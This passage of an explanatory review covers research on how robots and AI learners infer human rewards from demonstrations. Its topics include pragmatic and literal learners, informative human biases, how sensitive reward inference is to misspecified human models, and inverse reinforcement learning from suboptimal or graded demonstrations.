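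The test took place in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, where both players can chop and slice but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, while the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, the literal robot fails to work out what she wants, but the pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup. The human makes the same moves with both robots, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's assumption.

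With four possible recipes and a robot that started with no preference between them, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Fully rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cooks as if alone, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Human teaches, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

These figures combine two changes, since the human teaches in one row and not in the other. The simulated human also behaved exactly as the robot expected.

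The kitchen simulations by Malik and colleagues separate the two changes by pairing each kind of human with each kind of robot. Among robots that expected a noisy human, the pragmatic one, which assumed it was being taught, made the right meal with a noisy teacher 97% of the time, compared with 75% for the literal one. When the noisy human wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot succeeded 41% of the time and the literal one 48%. Among robots that expected a perfectly rational human, the pragmatic and literal versions were within five percentage points of each other whatever the human did.

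In 2018, Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They knew that one was a "student" that expected them to teach it (the pragmatic robot) and the other an "observer" that would watch them do the task. The pragmatic robot's overall advantage was marginal (p = 0.08) and was clear only in the hardest version, with five possible recipes, but 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Many described behaving similarly with both robots, and one tried to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either. If people teach even when a robot doesn't expect it, the pragmatic assumption will often be right. However, most of these participants had a technical background, and each meal took only two rounds.

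In 2018, Ho and colleagues built a literal and a pragmatic observer for their coloured-tile task and gave both observers 100 simulated paths for each reward function and kind of demonstrator. Demonstrations from the simulated teacher and pragmatic interpretation each raised the probability of the correct answer. As in ChefWorld, the simulated teacher followed the model that the pragmatic observer used to interpret its demonstrations.

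Ho and colleagues' experiment with human observers is more informative about mistaken assumptions. Observers judged slightly better after reading that the demonstrator was trying to teach them. This was false for half of the people who read it, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether it was true. So there is no evidence that people did worse because they wrongly believed they were being taught. However, the effect was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the people who were told the truth and those who were misled.

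*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) uses "pragmatic" differently, for a learner that doesn't assume anyone is teaching. This learner gets an extra reward when it can infer its own goal from its own movements, and the teacher tells it whether it guessed each demonstration's goal correctly. The paper paired naive and pedagogical simulated teachers with literal and pragmatic learners that stacked blocks. Suppose the goal is to put a blue block next to a green one, which is already beside a red one. A naive teacher might move the blue block over, which leaves it unclear whether red or green matters. The pedagogical teacher moves the green block away from the red one instead. Pragmatic learners with pedagogical teachers learned faster than literal learners with naive teachers, especially from few demonstrations.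 The result supports a way of training learners, but has little bearing on whether they should assume that people are teaching them.

### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan compare the two ways in which a robot can misjudge a person. Write H₀ for a person who is only doing the task, H₁ for a teacher, R₀ for the literal learner and R₁ for the pragmatic one, which they call the pedagogic robot. U(H, R) is the payoff that the human and robot share. It can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward function. The theorem ranks all four pairs:

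U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to a teacher, so R₀ cannot do better with one.
2. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who ignores the robot.
3. R₀ is the best response to someone who is only doing the task, so R₁ cannot do better with that person.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. In the grass example the four values are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25.

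The first and third lines make the strong assumption that each robot gives the best response to a kind of person, which requires an exact model of how such people behave and the right starting odds. The second line requires only that teaching a literal robot does no harm compared with simply doing the task, so the teacher doesn't have to find the best demonstration or even be particularly rational. A confusing lesson could violate this requirement. The proof also requires a shared payoff, so it doesn't apply if the robot's designer counts only the robot's accuracy while the person also cares about the time spent teaching.

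The theorem doesn't settle which robot to build, because the two mismatched pairs contain different people and a designer can choose only the robot. The designer needs to know how much a pragmatic robot gains with teachers and how much it loses with everyone else, and the ranking doesn't compare those amounts. In the grass example, it gains 1 with a teacher and loses 0.25 otherwise, so it does better on average if more than one person in five teaches. The theorem does imply that the literal robot has the better worst case, because its lower payoff is U(H₀, R₀) and the pragmatic robot can do no better than that with someone who isn't teaching.

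### A test with real demonstrators

Milli and Dragan tested what happens when people don't fit the models, using the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016. For each demonstration, a literal learner and a pragmatic learner each estimated which of the eight reward functions was the true one. Both learners modelled people with the formulas and settings from the 2018 paper.

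The literal learner was most accurate with people who had been asked to teach. The pragmatic learner was slightly less accurate with them, but the difference was not significant. Both learners were less accurate with people who were only doing the task, and the pragmatic learner was the worse of the two. These results favour the literal learner more strongly than the theorem does, because in the theorem a pragmatic learner paired with a teacher does best. On these data, a designer would have had no reason to choose the pragmatic learner, whatever share of people taught.

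When programs that followed the models gave the demonstrations, the pragmatic learner did better with teachers, as the theorem predicts. So the real teachers must have differed from the model of a teacher. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them weren't teaching much, so they checked which model fit each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to teach.

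They then simulated a group in which 70% of demonstrators taught and the rest only did the task. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. In a second simulation, each person could switch between teaching and doing the task from one step to the next, following the teaching model with probability α at each step. The best fit to the whole group was α = 0.5, and when everyone had that value, the pragmatic learner was still 97% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had the α that fitted one real participant, because α varied greatly between participants.

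Even a mixture with α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 described the real teachers far better than either pure model. A likely reason is that the probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a single step that is almost impossible under a model can make that model fit badly. If a step has a probability of one in a million under the teaching model and one half under the other model, mixing in 1% of the second model raises the probability to about one in 200. Such a step could also mislead a pragmatic learner into nearly ruling out the true reward function.

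However, a loss of ten points would still have left the pragmatic learner ahead of the literal one, so these mixtures explain only part of the result. Real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that neither simulation included. Milli and Dragan think the stronger argument for a literal learner is that it coped better with departures from the model that nobody had identified.

### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

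Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of teachers didn't improve its guesses. The model they tried, the step-by-step mixture, predicted the demonstrations much better. They also use a small invented data set to prove that a model can predict behaviour better and yet infer the reward worse.

In the grass example, suppose a robot has records of nine walks, three by people who were allowed on the grass and six by people who weren't. Two models assign the same probabilities to the three kinds of walk below when the walker is allowed on the grass (2/3, 1/3 and 0), but different probabilities when the walker isn't.

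| Walk | Times seen, grass allowed | Times seen, grass forbidden | Model A, grass forbidden | Model B, grass forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Along the pavement | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| On a long detour | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A predicts the walks better than model B. Its probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly, and it assigns the nine walks together four times the probability that model B does.

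Now let the robot infer whether grass was allowed, starting each time at even odds. Under either model, a walk over the grass or a long detour settles the question, so only the three pavement walks are uncertain. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 each time, or (1/2)³ = 0.125 for all three. Model B gives "forbidden" 2/3, which is the right answer for two of the three walks, so its total is (2/3)² × 1/3 = 0.148. (The paper prints the first exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but there are only two such walks.)

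A model's predictive accuracy depends on every part of the behaviour, but inferring the reward function depends on how the probability of the same behaviour differs between reward functions. A model could therefore become much better at predicting people's aimless steps, for example, without giving the learner any new information about which colours are safe.

This example also depends on the robot starting with even odds, which are wrong for this data set because six of the nine people weren't allowed on the grass. If the robot started with 2/3 for "forbidden", model A would also give 2/3 after a pavement walk and reach 0.148. With the right odds and an exact model of behaviour, no other model can do better on average. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer inaccurate models, but it shows that predictive accuracy is an unreliable way to choose between imperfect ones. Designers could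 instead fit a model to infer rewards accurately, though Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute because every evaluation involves all the candidate reward functions.

### Why the evidence seems to conflict

The studies that favour pragmatic learners and the one that favours literal learners used different demonstrators. In the simulations of ChefWorld and the coloured tiles, a program generated the teaching behaviour from the same formula that the pragmatic learner used to interpret it. Milli and Dragan kept the formula in the learner but used real people as demonstrators. A pragmatic learner is more vulnerable to this change because it draws conclusions from what a person didn't do. In the grass example, it becomes certain only because it assumes a teacher would have walked on the grass. If a real teacher forgets to, or thinks the pavement is the clearer signal, the learner's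 conclusion is wrong.

The model's settings may also have put the pragmatic learner at a disadvantage. Ho and colleagues chose them to make the simulated paths look like the human ones, not to help a learner recover rewards. The test therefore shows that one reasonable pragmatic learner failed to beat a literal one, but another might have done better.

Human observers are pragmatic learners too, and they did slightly better when they believed someone was teaching them. Their understanding of how people teach is presumably richer than the formula. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the human observers judged each colour separately, whereas a robot in the reanalysis had to get the whole reward function right.

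The participants in the 2018 kitchen pilot knew which robot treated their actions as teaching and saw its move before choosing their own. The people who crossed the coloured tiles had no contact with the learner. The pragmatic assumption that a person is teaching is therefore safer when the person knows about it and can respond to the robot than when the learner uses recordings of people whose intentions nobody knows.

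### Working out how someone teaches

A robot doesn't have to commit itself to one assumption. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, give it a joint belief about the reward θ and the person's teaching strategy φ. After seeing action u in state x, it updates both:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) × π(u | x, θ, φ)

Here π is the probability that a person with that reward and that strategy would take the action. In the grass example, suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether grass is allowed and also on whether the person is teaching. If the person takes the pavement, the four combinations score as follows:

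| | Person is teaching | Person is only doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Grass forbidden | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |

The scores add up to 0.625, so "forbidden" gets 0.5/0.625 = 80%, between the literal learner's 67% and the pragmatic learner's 100%. The probability that the person is teaching falls from 50% to 40%. If the robot later finds out that grass was allowed, it can conclude that the person wasn't teaching and should interpret that person's next walk literally. Ho and colleagues also allow for such observers in their 2021 theory, but concentrate on the simpler cases.

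Losey and O'Malley first tried the idea on a robot that sorts screws into short and long. The person points to one short screw, and the robot has to infer the cut-off. A helpful teacher usually points to a screw close to the cut-off, while another person might pick any short screw. A robot that assumes the person is a helpful teacher would tend to set the cut-off too low if the person had just picked any short screw. In simulations with 100,000 users, the robot that inferred each user's strategy made fewer errors than robots that always assumed the same strategy. This remained true over repeated rounds when 90% of users were helpful teachers and the robot had started by treating both strategies as equally likely.

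Partial pragmatism takes less computation. The robot averages over strategies in fixed proportions that it never updates. This worked well when the proportions were right. When the robot assumed an even split but 90% of users were helpful teachers, it did worse than a robot that assumed all users were helpful teachers.

In a second simulation on small grids, the simulated users were biased, to different degrees, towards squares with high or low immediate reward. The robot that inferred each user's bias lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme. But Losey and O'Malley didn't compare it with an ordinary literal learner, which assumes no bias, so the test doesn't show that inferring the strategy is better than taking demonstrations literally. The method also assumes that a person's strategy stays constant and doesn't react to the robot, although earlier experiments found that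 people change their demonstrations in response to a robot's feedback.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models adapt to a partner in this way, using written instructions in place of demonstrations. In a block-building game, both partners sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. The obvious guess from context was always right with the pragmatic partner, but with the literal partner it was wrong for 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Once a player knows the partners, it should never question the pragmatic one. It should question the literal one when an instruction is incomplete, because guessing from context loses an average of 3.3 points and asking earns 5.

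Three models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, did not play this way. In a separate version of the game without questions, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure.

| Model | Drop in confidence with the literal partner | Questions to the pragmatic partner | Questions to the literal partner | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
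| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence the most but asked almost no questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either partner. In an earlier experiment with people, the 40 participants who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of rounds with the literal partner and 27.5% with the pragmatic one, even though they never got an answer. A robot that learns from demonstrations similarly risks recognising that its teacher is unreliable but acting on the demonstration anyway.

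### Robots that people can correct or teach more easily

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply directly to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, "regardless of modeling accuracy", and so gives people more control over the result. In their block-building example, suppose that one person in five wants the shape with both new blocks at the side, and that the robot knows this.

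The literal robot always builds the other shape, which has one block on top, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people teach. The pragmatic robot is always right if people who want that shape signal it by starting on top. If they don't signal, half of them happen to start at the side and the robot builds the wrong shape for them, so it is right only 60% of the time.

A more responsive robot can therefore still misunderstand people who aren't teaching, but it lets them correct the misunderstanding. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can start on top next time, whereas people who want the rarer shape can't get it from the literal robot whatever they do. This is a good argument for pragmatic robots in tasks that people repeat, provided they notice the pattern. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support the argument with proofs and a simulated example, but have no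 data on whether people would notice the pattern.

Milli and Dragan instead suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach. A literal learner also benefits from good teaching, and the person doesn't have to guess what it expects from a teacher. The human data give this some support, because Ho and colleagues' observers benefited much more from watching someone who was trying to teach than from believing that the person was trying to teach.

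To teach a robot well, a person still has to know what it hasn't understood. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a robot that corrects its teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it has learned. The robot estimates what the person thinks it knows, then picks the statement that would most efficiently make that belief more accurate. The paper cites an earlier study with people in which statements chosen to allow for a teacher's possible biases led to more informative teaching. In the yard, the robot could report that it is still unsure about gravel, and the person would then know that stepping onto the drive was worth the detour.

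## When biased behaviour reveals more than optimal behaviour

A biased person can reveal more about a reward function than an optimal demonstrator would, even without intending to teach. For example, someone who never looks more than a few steps ahead may make mistakes that depend on what they want, and an observer who understands those mistakes can use them to infer the reward function. A pragmatic learner would be wrong to interpret this person's actions as teaching, because the person isn't choosing them for the robot's benefit.

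Suppose one of two actions is better than the other by either 1 or 4, and the learner starts at even odds between these two gaps. An optimal demonstrator picks the better action every time in both cases, so even a thousand observations would leave the learner at even odds. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 98% of the time if the gap is 4. After ten such picks in a row, the probability of the larger gap is

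0.982¹⁰ / (0.982¹⁰ + 0.731¹⁰) = 0.834 / (0.834 + 0.044) ≈ 0.95

The learner would learn even more from a mistake. If the first pick were the worse action, the probability of the larger gap would fall from 50% to about 6%.

The size of the gap would matter if the better action carried an extra penalty of 2, because only a person with a gap of 4 would still prefer it.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measure how informative behaviour is by the mutual information between the policy π and the reward parameters θ:

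I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(θ) is the learner's initial uncertainty about the reward, and H(θ | π) is the average uncertainty that remains once it knows the policy. Two equally likely gaps give one bit of uncertainty. The optimal policy is the same for both gaps, so it reveals nothing about which one is correct. The Boltzmann-rational policies differ, so knowing the policy exactly reveals the whole bit. A single action reveals only about 0.11 bits on average, because the learner has to estimate the policy from a sample of choices.

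Noise helps the learner most when it is moderate. With β = 0.1, the demonstrator picks the better action 52% or 60% of the time, and the learner would need many observations to tell these rates apart. With β = 10, both rates are above 99.99%, so the behaviour is almost as uninformative as optimal behaviour.

An optimal demonstrator can also reveal the gap if someone observes the choice with the extra cost of 2. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that observers need to see choices near the break-even point to recover a person's preferences exactly, although these are probably also the hardest choices for people to make. A biased person may reveal the same information without anyone arranging the environment for that purpose.

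### Biases as changes to planning

An optimal planner works out the value V of each state with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over the next states s′

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows and averages over the possible next states. It then takes the action with the highest average. Chan and colleagues create biased demonstrators by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

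| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | Better actions are only more likely |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem too likely |
| Reward | Prospect-theory bias | Large gains and losses feel smaller, and losses can weigh more than gains |
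| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | The best moment counts instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopia | Later rewards count too little, or not at all beyond a horizon |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply at first and then more slowly |

The first simulations used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states could each carry one of four rewards, giving 64 candidate reward functions. A Bayesian learner that knew the type and strength of the bias watched up to 30 steps. It was scored by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better.

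With enough steps, every type of bias except the prospect-theory one had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with an optimal demonstrator. A particular degree of optimism was the most informative. The second most informative was a setting of the illusion-of-control model that reverses the illusion, making an outcome with a 90% chance seem to have only about a 55% chance. The third was Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

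Chan and colleagues used the best setting of each bias in their statistical comparison. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so the result doesn't mean that biased people are usually more informative.

A five-by-five grid of ice shows how the advantage arises. The demonstrator slips to one side on 20% of moves, loses 10 by falling into a hole, and can reach two squares that are each worth between 0 and 4. In one layout, an optimal demonstrator makes a detour round a hole to a square worth 4, whether the nearer square is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic demonstrator who plans five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so an observer can tell the two cases apart from the myopic route but not from the optimal one. Optimism can have a similar effect. Next to a hole, an optimal demonstrator moves away from it regardless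 of where the larger reward is, while an optimistic one risks a fall and heads for the larger reward.

In the last simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The learner had to infer which of four possible weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. They also tried a second algorithm, which searches for the single most likely set of weights.

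| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred weights to true weights (1 = same direction) | Reward from driving by the inferred weights (1 = best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A learner that gave each of the four weights a probability of 25% would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The driver with the longest horizon therefore taught the learner almost nothing. The loss of 0.690 at the shortest horizon is about what the learner would have after narrowing the four weights down to two. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if speed mattered enough to them, and otherwise merged. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in every case.

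The more informative drivers thus drove worse, sometimes dangerously. Even seven steps is a short horizon, so the test compares more myopic drivers with less myopic ones. The second algorithm's results look better than they should because its search started from the true weights.

All these demonstrators were simulated. Researchers can't assign a bias to a person, and they have no independent record of a person's true reward function to check an inference against. It is therefore unknown whether people's actual biases have the parameter values that make behaviour informative. Chan and colleagues nevertheless suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate.

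### How large the advantage can be

Chan and colleagues prove that for any number of states there are decision problems in which the optimal policy reveals nothing about the reward function, while some irrational policy reveals it completely. In their construction, one action gives a reward of θ, which is always positive, and the others give none. An optimal demonstrator always takes the first action, whatever θ is. The irrational demonstrator has a numbered list of policies and follows the one whose number is θ. The policy is a code for θ, like the binary messages in Hadfield-Menell's maze, and the learner can decode it only with the same list. Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality contrived.

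Their other proposition is about ordinary noise. In a family of problems with one state and two actions, Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals the reward function completely, however many candidates there are, and optimal behaviour again reveals nothing. Suppose the actions are worth θ and 0, and p is how often the person picks the better one. Each θ gives a different p, so a learner that knows p and β can calculate

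θ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

With β = 1, p = 0.731 gives a gap of 1 and p = 0.982 gives a gap of 4.

Given enough data, the learner loses nothing by watching the noisy person, because that person's most frequent action in each state is the optimal one. However, the proof assumes the learner knows p exactly. A gap of 4 leads to about 1.8 mistakes in 100 choices and a gap of 5 to about 0.7, so the learner could easily confuse the two even after 100 choices.

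*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an observer can infer a person's preferences while the person is still learning them, as when a viewer is finding out which films they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss per choice eventually disappears, it can learn which action the person prefers in each state but not by how much. A viewer who always picks the same film may love it or may like every film equally. If the person's choices approach Boltzmann-rational ones, the observer can recover the rewards by counting how often the person picks each action. The paper gives a bound on the error, but the bound is weaker when the person rarely chooses some of the actions.

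Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model is itself demanding, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action to make mistakes at the right rate.

### When the learner assumes the wrong bias

All of these advantages depend on the learner knowing how the person's behaviour is biased. Suppose someone can go to a nearby square worth 1 or a distant square worth either 1 or 4, but is too myopic to notice the distant one, so they go to the nearby square three times. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 calculates that each trip has a probability of 50% if the distant square is worth 1 and only 4.7% if it is worth 4. Starting from even odds, the learner concludes after three trips that the probability that the distant square is worth 4 is less than 0.1%.

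The trips gave no information about the distant square, so the learner should still be at even odds, with a log loss of 0.69. Instead, it has become almost certain, which raises its average log loss to about 3.5, so it would have done better to ignore the person.

Chan and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. When the learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than its starting beliefs. The harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short horizon, was better than ignoring myopia.

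Preference learning for language models usually assumes uniform noise too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and the learner infers a reward function from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods fix a single β for all comparisons, which treats every departure from the reward function as random noise. The paper proposes adjusting β so that comparisons count more when they are likely to reflect what people really want.

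A learner might instead try to discover the bias from data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this is impossible without further assumptions. For example, someone who walks round a lawn may dislike grass and choose routes well, or may love grass and always choose the worst route, and both explanations fit every observation equally well.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore added assumptions. One learner first worked out how the demonstrator planned from tasks whose rewards it knew. Another started by assuming that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, then adjusted that assumption to fit the behaviour. Both used neural networks that imitate planning. The demonstrators were simulated, with and without added noise. Some were optimal, and others were myopic, overconfident or biased in other ways.

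| What the learner assumed | Average reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% |
| Bias learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Bias learned from a nearly optimal starting point | 86% |
| Bias learned with no starting point | 3% |

Learning the bias helped, but the neural networks planned poorly. With an optimal demonstrator, the learners that inferred the bias earned about 86–87% of the maximum reward, while one that planned exactly with the right model earned 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from poor planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They also scored learners only on the reward collected in the same grid, where finding the best square was often enough. A learner could therefore score well with an inaccurate reward function that would fail elsewhere.

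### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that it can lead to a very large one. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. This person differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

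Under an extra condition, they show that the error in the reward stays proportional to the error in the model:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward and θ* the true one. D is the average divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, over the states the person visits. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. The number c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward.

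The limit can still be loose. For a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two actions with β = 1, c is about 0.2 if the gap between them can't be larger than 1, but only 0.018 if it can be as large as 4. The squared error can be up to about 10 times D in the first case and 113 times D in the second. The guarantee is weakest where behaviour hardly changes with the reward and is least informative.

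Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on three small grids and on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer how valuable the goal was in the grids, and where the pad was in the game. The simulated players were myopic, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning to play. In each case, smaller errors in the learner's model of the player went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

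Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people who played Lunar Lander in 2022. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, and gave the learner models that mixed this program with a nearly optimal player. The more closely the model resembled the human players, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position. This supports modelling people more accurately, but the reward was a single number and the human model was an average of ten players.

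Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between reward functions, which can be tiny even if the two functions rank everything in opposite orders. For example, with β = 1, a person for whom the first of two actions is better by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and a person for whom it is worse by 0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the model could lead a learner to confuse these two people. Hong and colleagues would count that as a small mistake, but Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible one, because they ignore the overall size of the rewards and compare only how the reward functions rank policies.

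Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the assumed discount factor γ can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose that entering a shed gives a reward of 90 and leaving it on the next step gives −100. Someone with γ = 0.89 values a visit at 90 − 89 = 1 and goes in, while someone with γ = 0.91 values it at 90 − 91 = −1 and stays out. A learner that assumes γ = 0.91 and sees the person with γ = 0.89 go in will rule out the true reward function. Small errors about where actions lead can have the same effect. A wrong value of β is harmless by their measure because it only rescales the rewards, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

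These proofs allow any reward function, including ones like the shed's in which large gains and losses almost cancel out. Chan and colleagues' learner had only 64 candidates in the random problems, which may be why a rough idea of the bias was often enough. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the candidates could avoid some of their results, as long as the candidates still include the true reward function. A designer who knows roughly what people might want can therefore use a cruder model of how they behave.

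### Using a limit on how badly someone acted

A learner may not need a detailed model of the bias if it knows an upper limit on the reward the person gave up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines an optimal demonstrator with others whose maximum loss is known, such as a professional racing driver and several amateurs.

In the yard, the total penalty is 4 for going round the lawn and 2 + 2x for crossing it, where x is the extra penalty for each square of grass. An optimal walker who goes round shows only that x is at least 1. Suppose a second walker crosses the lawn, and the robot knows that this person's total penalty is never more than 5 above the minimum. Crossing adds 2x − 2 compared with going round, so x can't be more than 3.5, an upper limit that the optimal walker's route doesn't provide. Poiani and colleagues show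 that a suboptimal demonstrator helps in this way only if they act differently from the optimal one, and helps most when the permitted excess over the minimum is small.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require any demonstrator to be optimal. For each person, their learner finds all the reward functions under which that person's loss stays within a stated limit, then keeps only those that pass for everyone. If the robot knows only that the first walker loses no more than 1, then 4 − (2 + 2x) ≤ 1, so x ≥ 0.5. Adding the second walker narrows x to between 0.5 and 3.5, even though neither walker is known to be optimal.

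Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set of reward functions, provided the earlier limits stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator has a small enough limit and does enough that no earlier demonstrator did. They also give two sets of conditions under which the remaining reward functions are nearly right. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to come close to optimal behaviour. The second requires their combined mistakes to rule out every seriously wrong reward function, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal.

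A constant reward function fits any behaviour, so the learner avoids choosing one by picking the reward function that gives the demonstrators the biggest advantage over a poor baseline, such as random behaviour.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one version, each simulated demonstrator knew about a different portal and ignored the rest, so none of them became more competent as the group grew. The score measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best behaviour under the inferred reward function. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored any given portal.

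A similar test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024, and five simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct sequence of tool calls above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The method doesn't need a model of how people go wrong, but someone has to supply a limit on how far they go wrong. A limit that is too loose rules out very little, while one that is too strict can rule out the true reward function. For example, if the real penalty for grass is 5, the second walker loses 8 by crossing the lawn, and a robot given a limit of 5 on that loss will wrongly infer that the penalty is at most 3.5. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while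 checking the results. The demonstrators could also supply the limits by saying how bad each demonstration was or by performing badly to an agreed degree.

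## Asking people for deliberately bad or graded demonstrations

A person who gives a bad demonstration can also tell the robot how bad it was. Suppose the robot has narrowed the extra penalty on each square of grass to either 1.5 or 3, and the true value is 3. With either value, the best route from the gate to the kitchen goes round the lawn, so an optimal demonstration can't show which is right. To show this, the person crosses the lawn and tells the robot that this route is worse than the best one by at least three extra squares of paving.

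If x is the extra penalty, crossing loses 2x − 2 compared with going round. The loss is 1 if x is 1.5 and 4 if x is 3. The person said the loss is at least 3, so x must be at least 2.5, and the robot can discard the candidate of 1.5. This walk is a negative demonstration, which means it is labeled as an example of what not to do.

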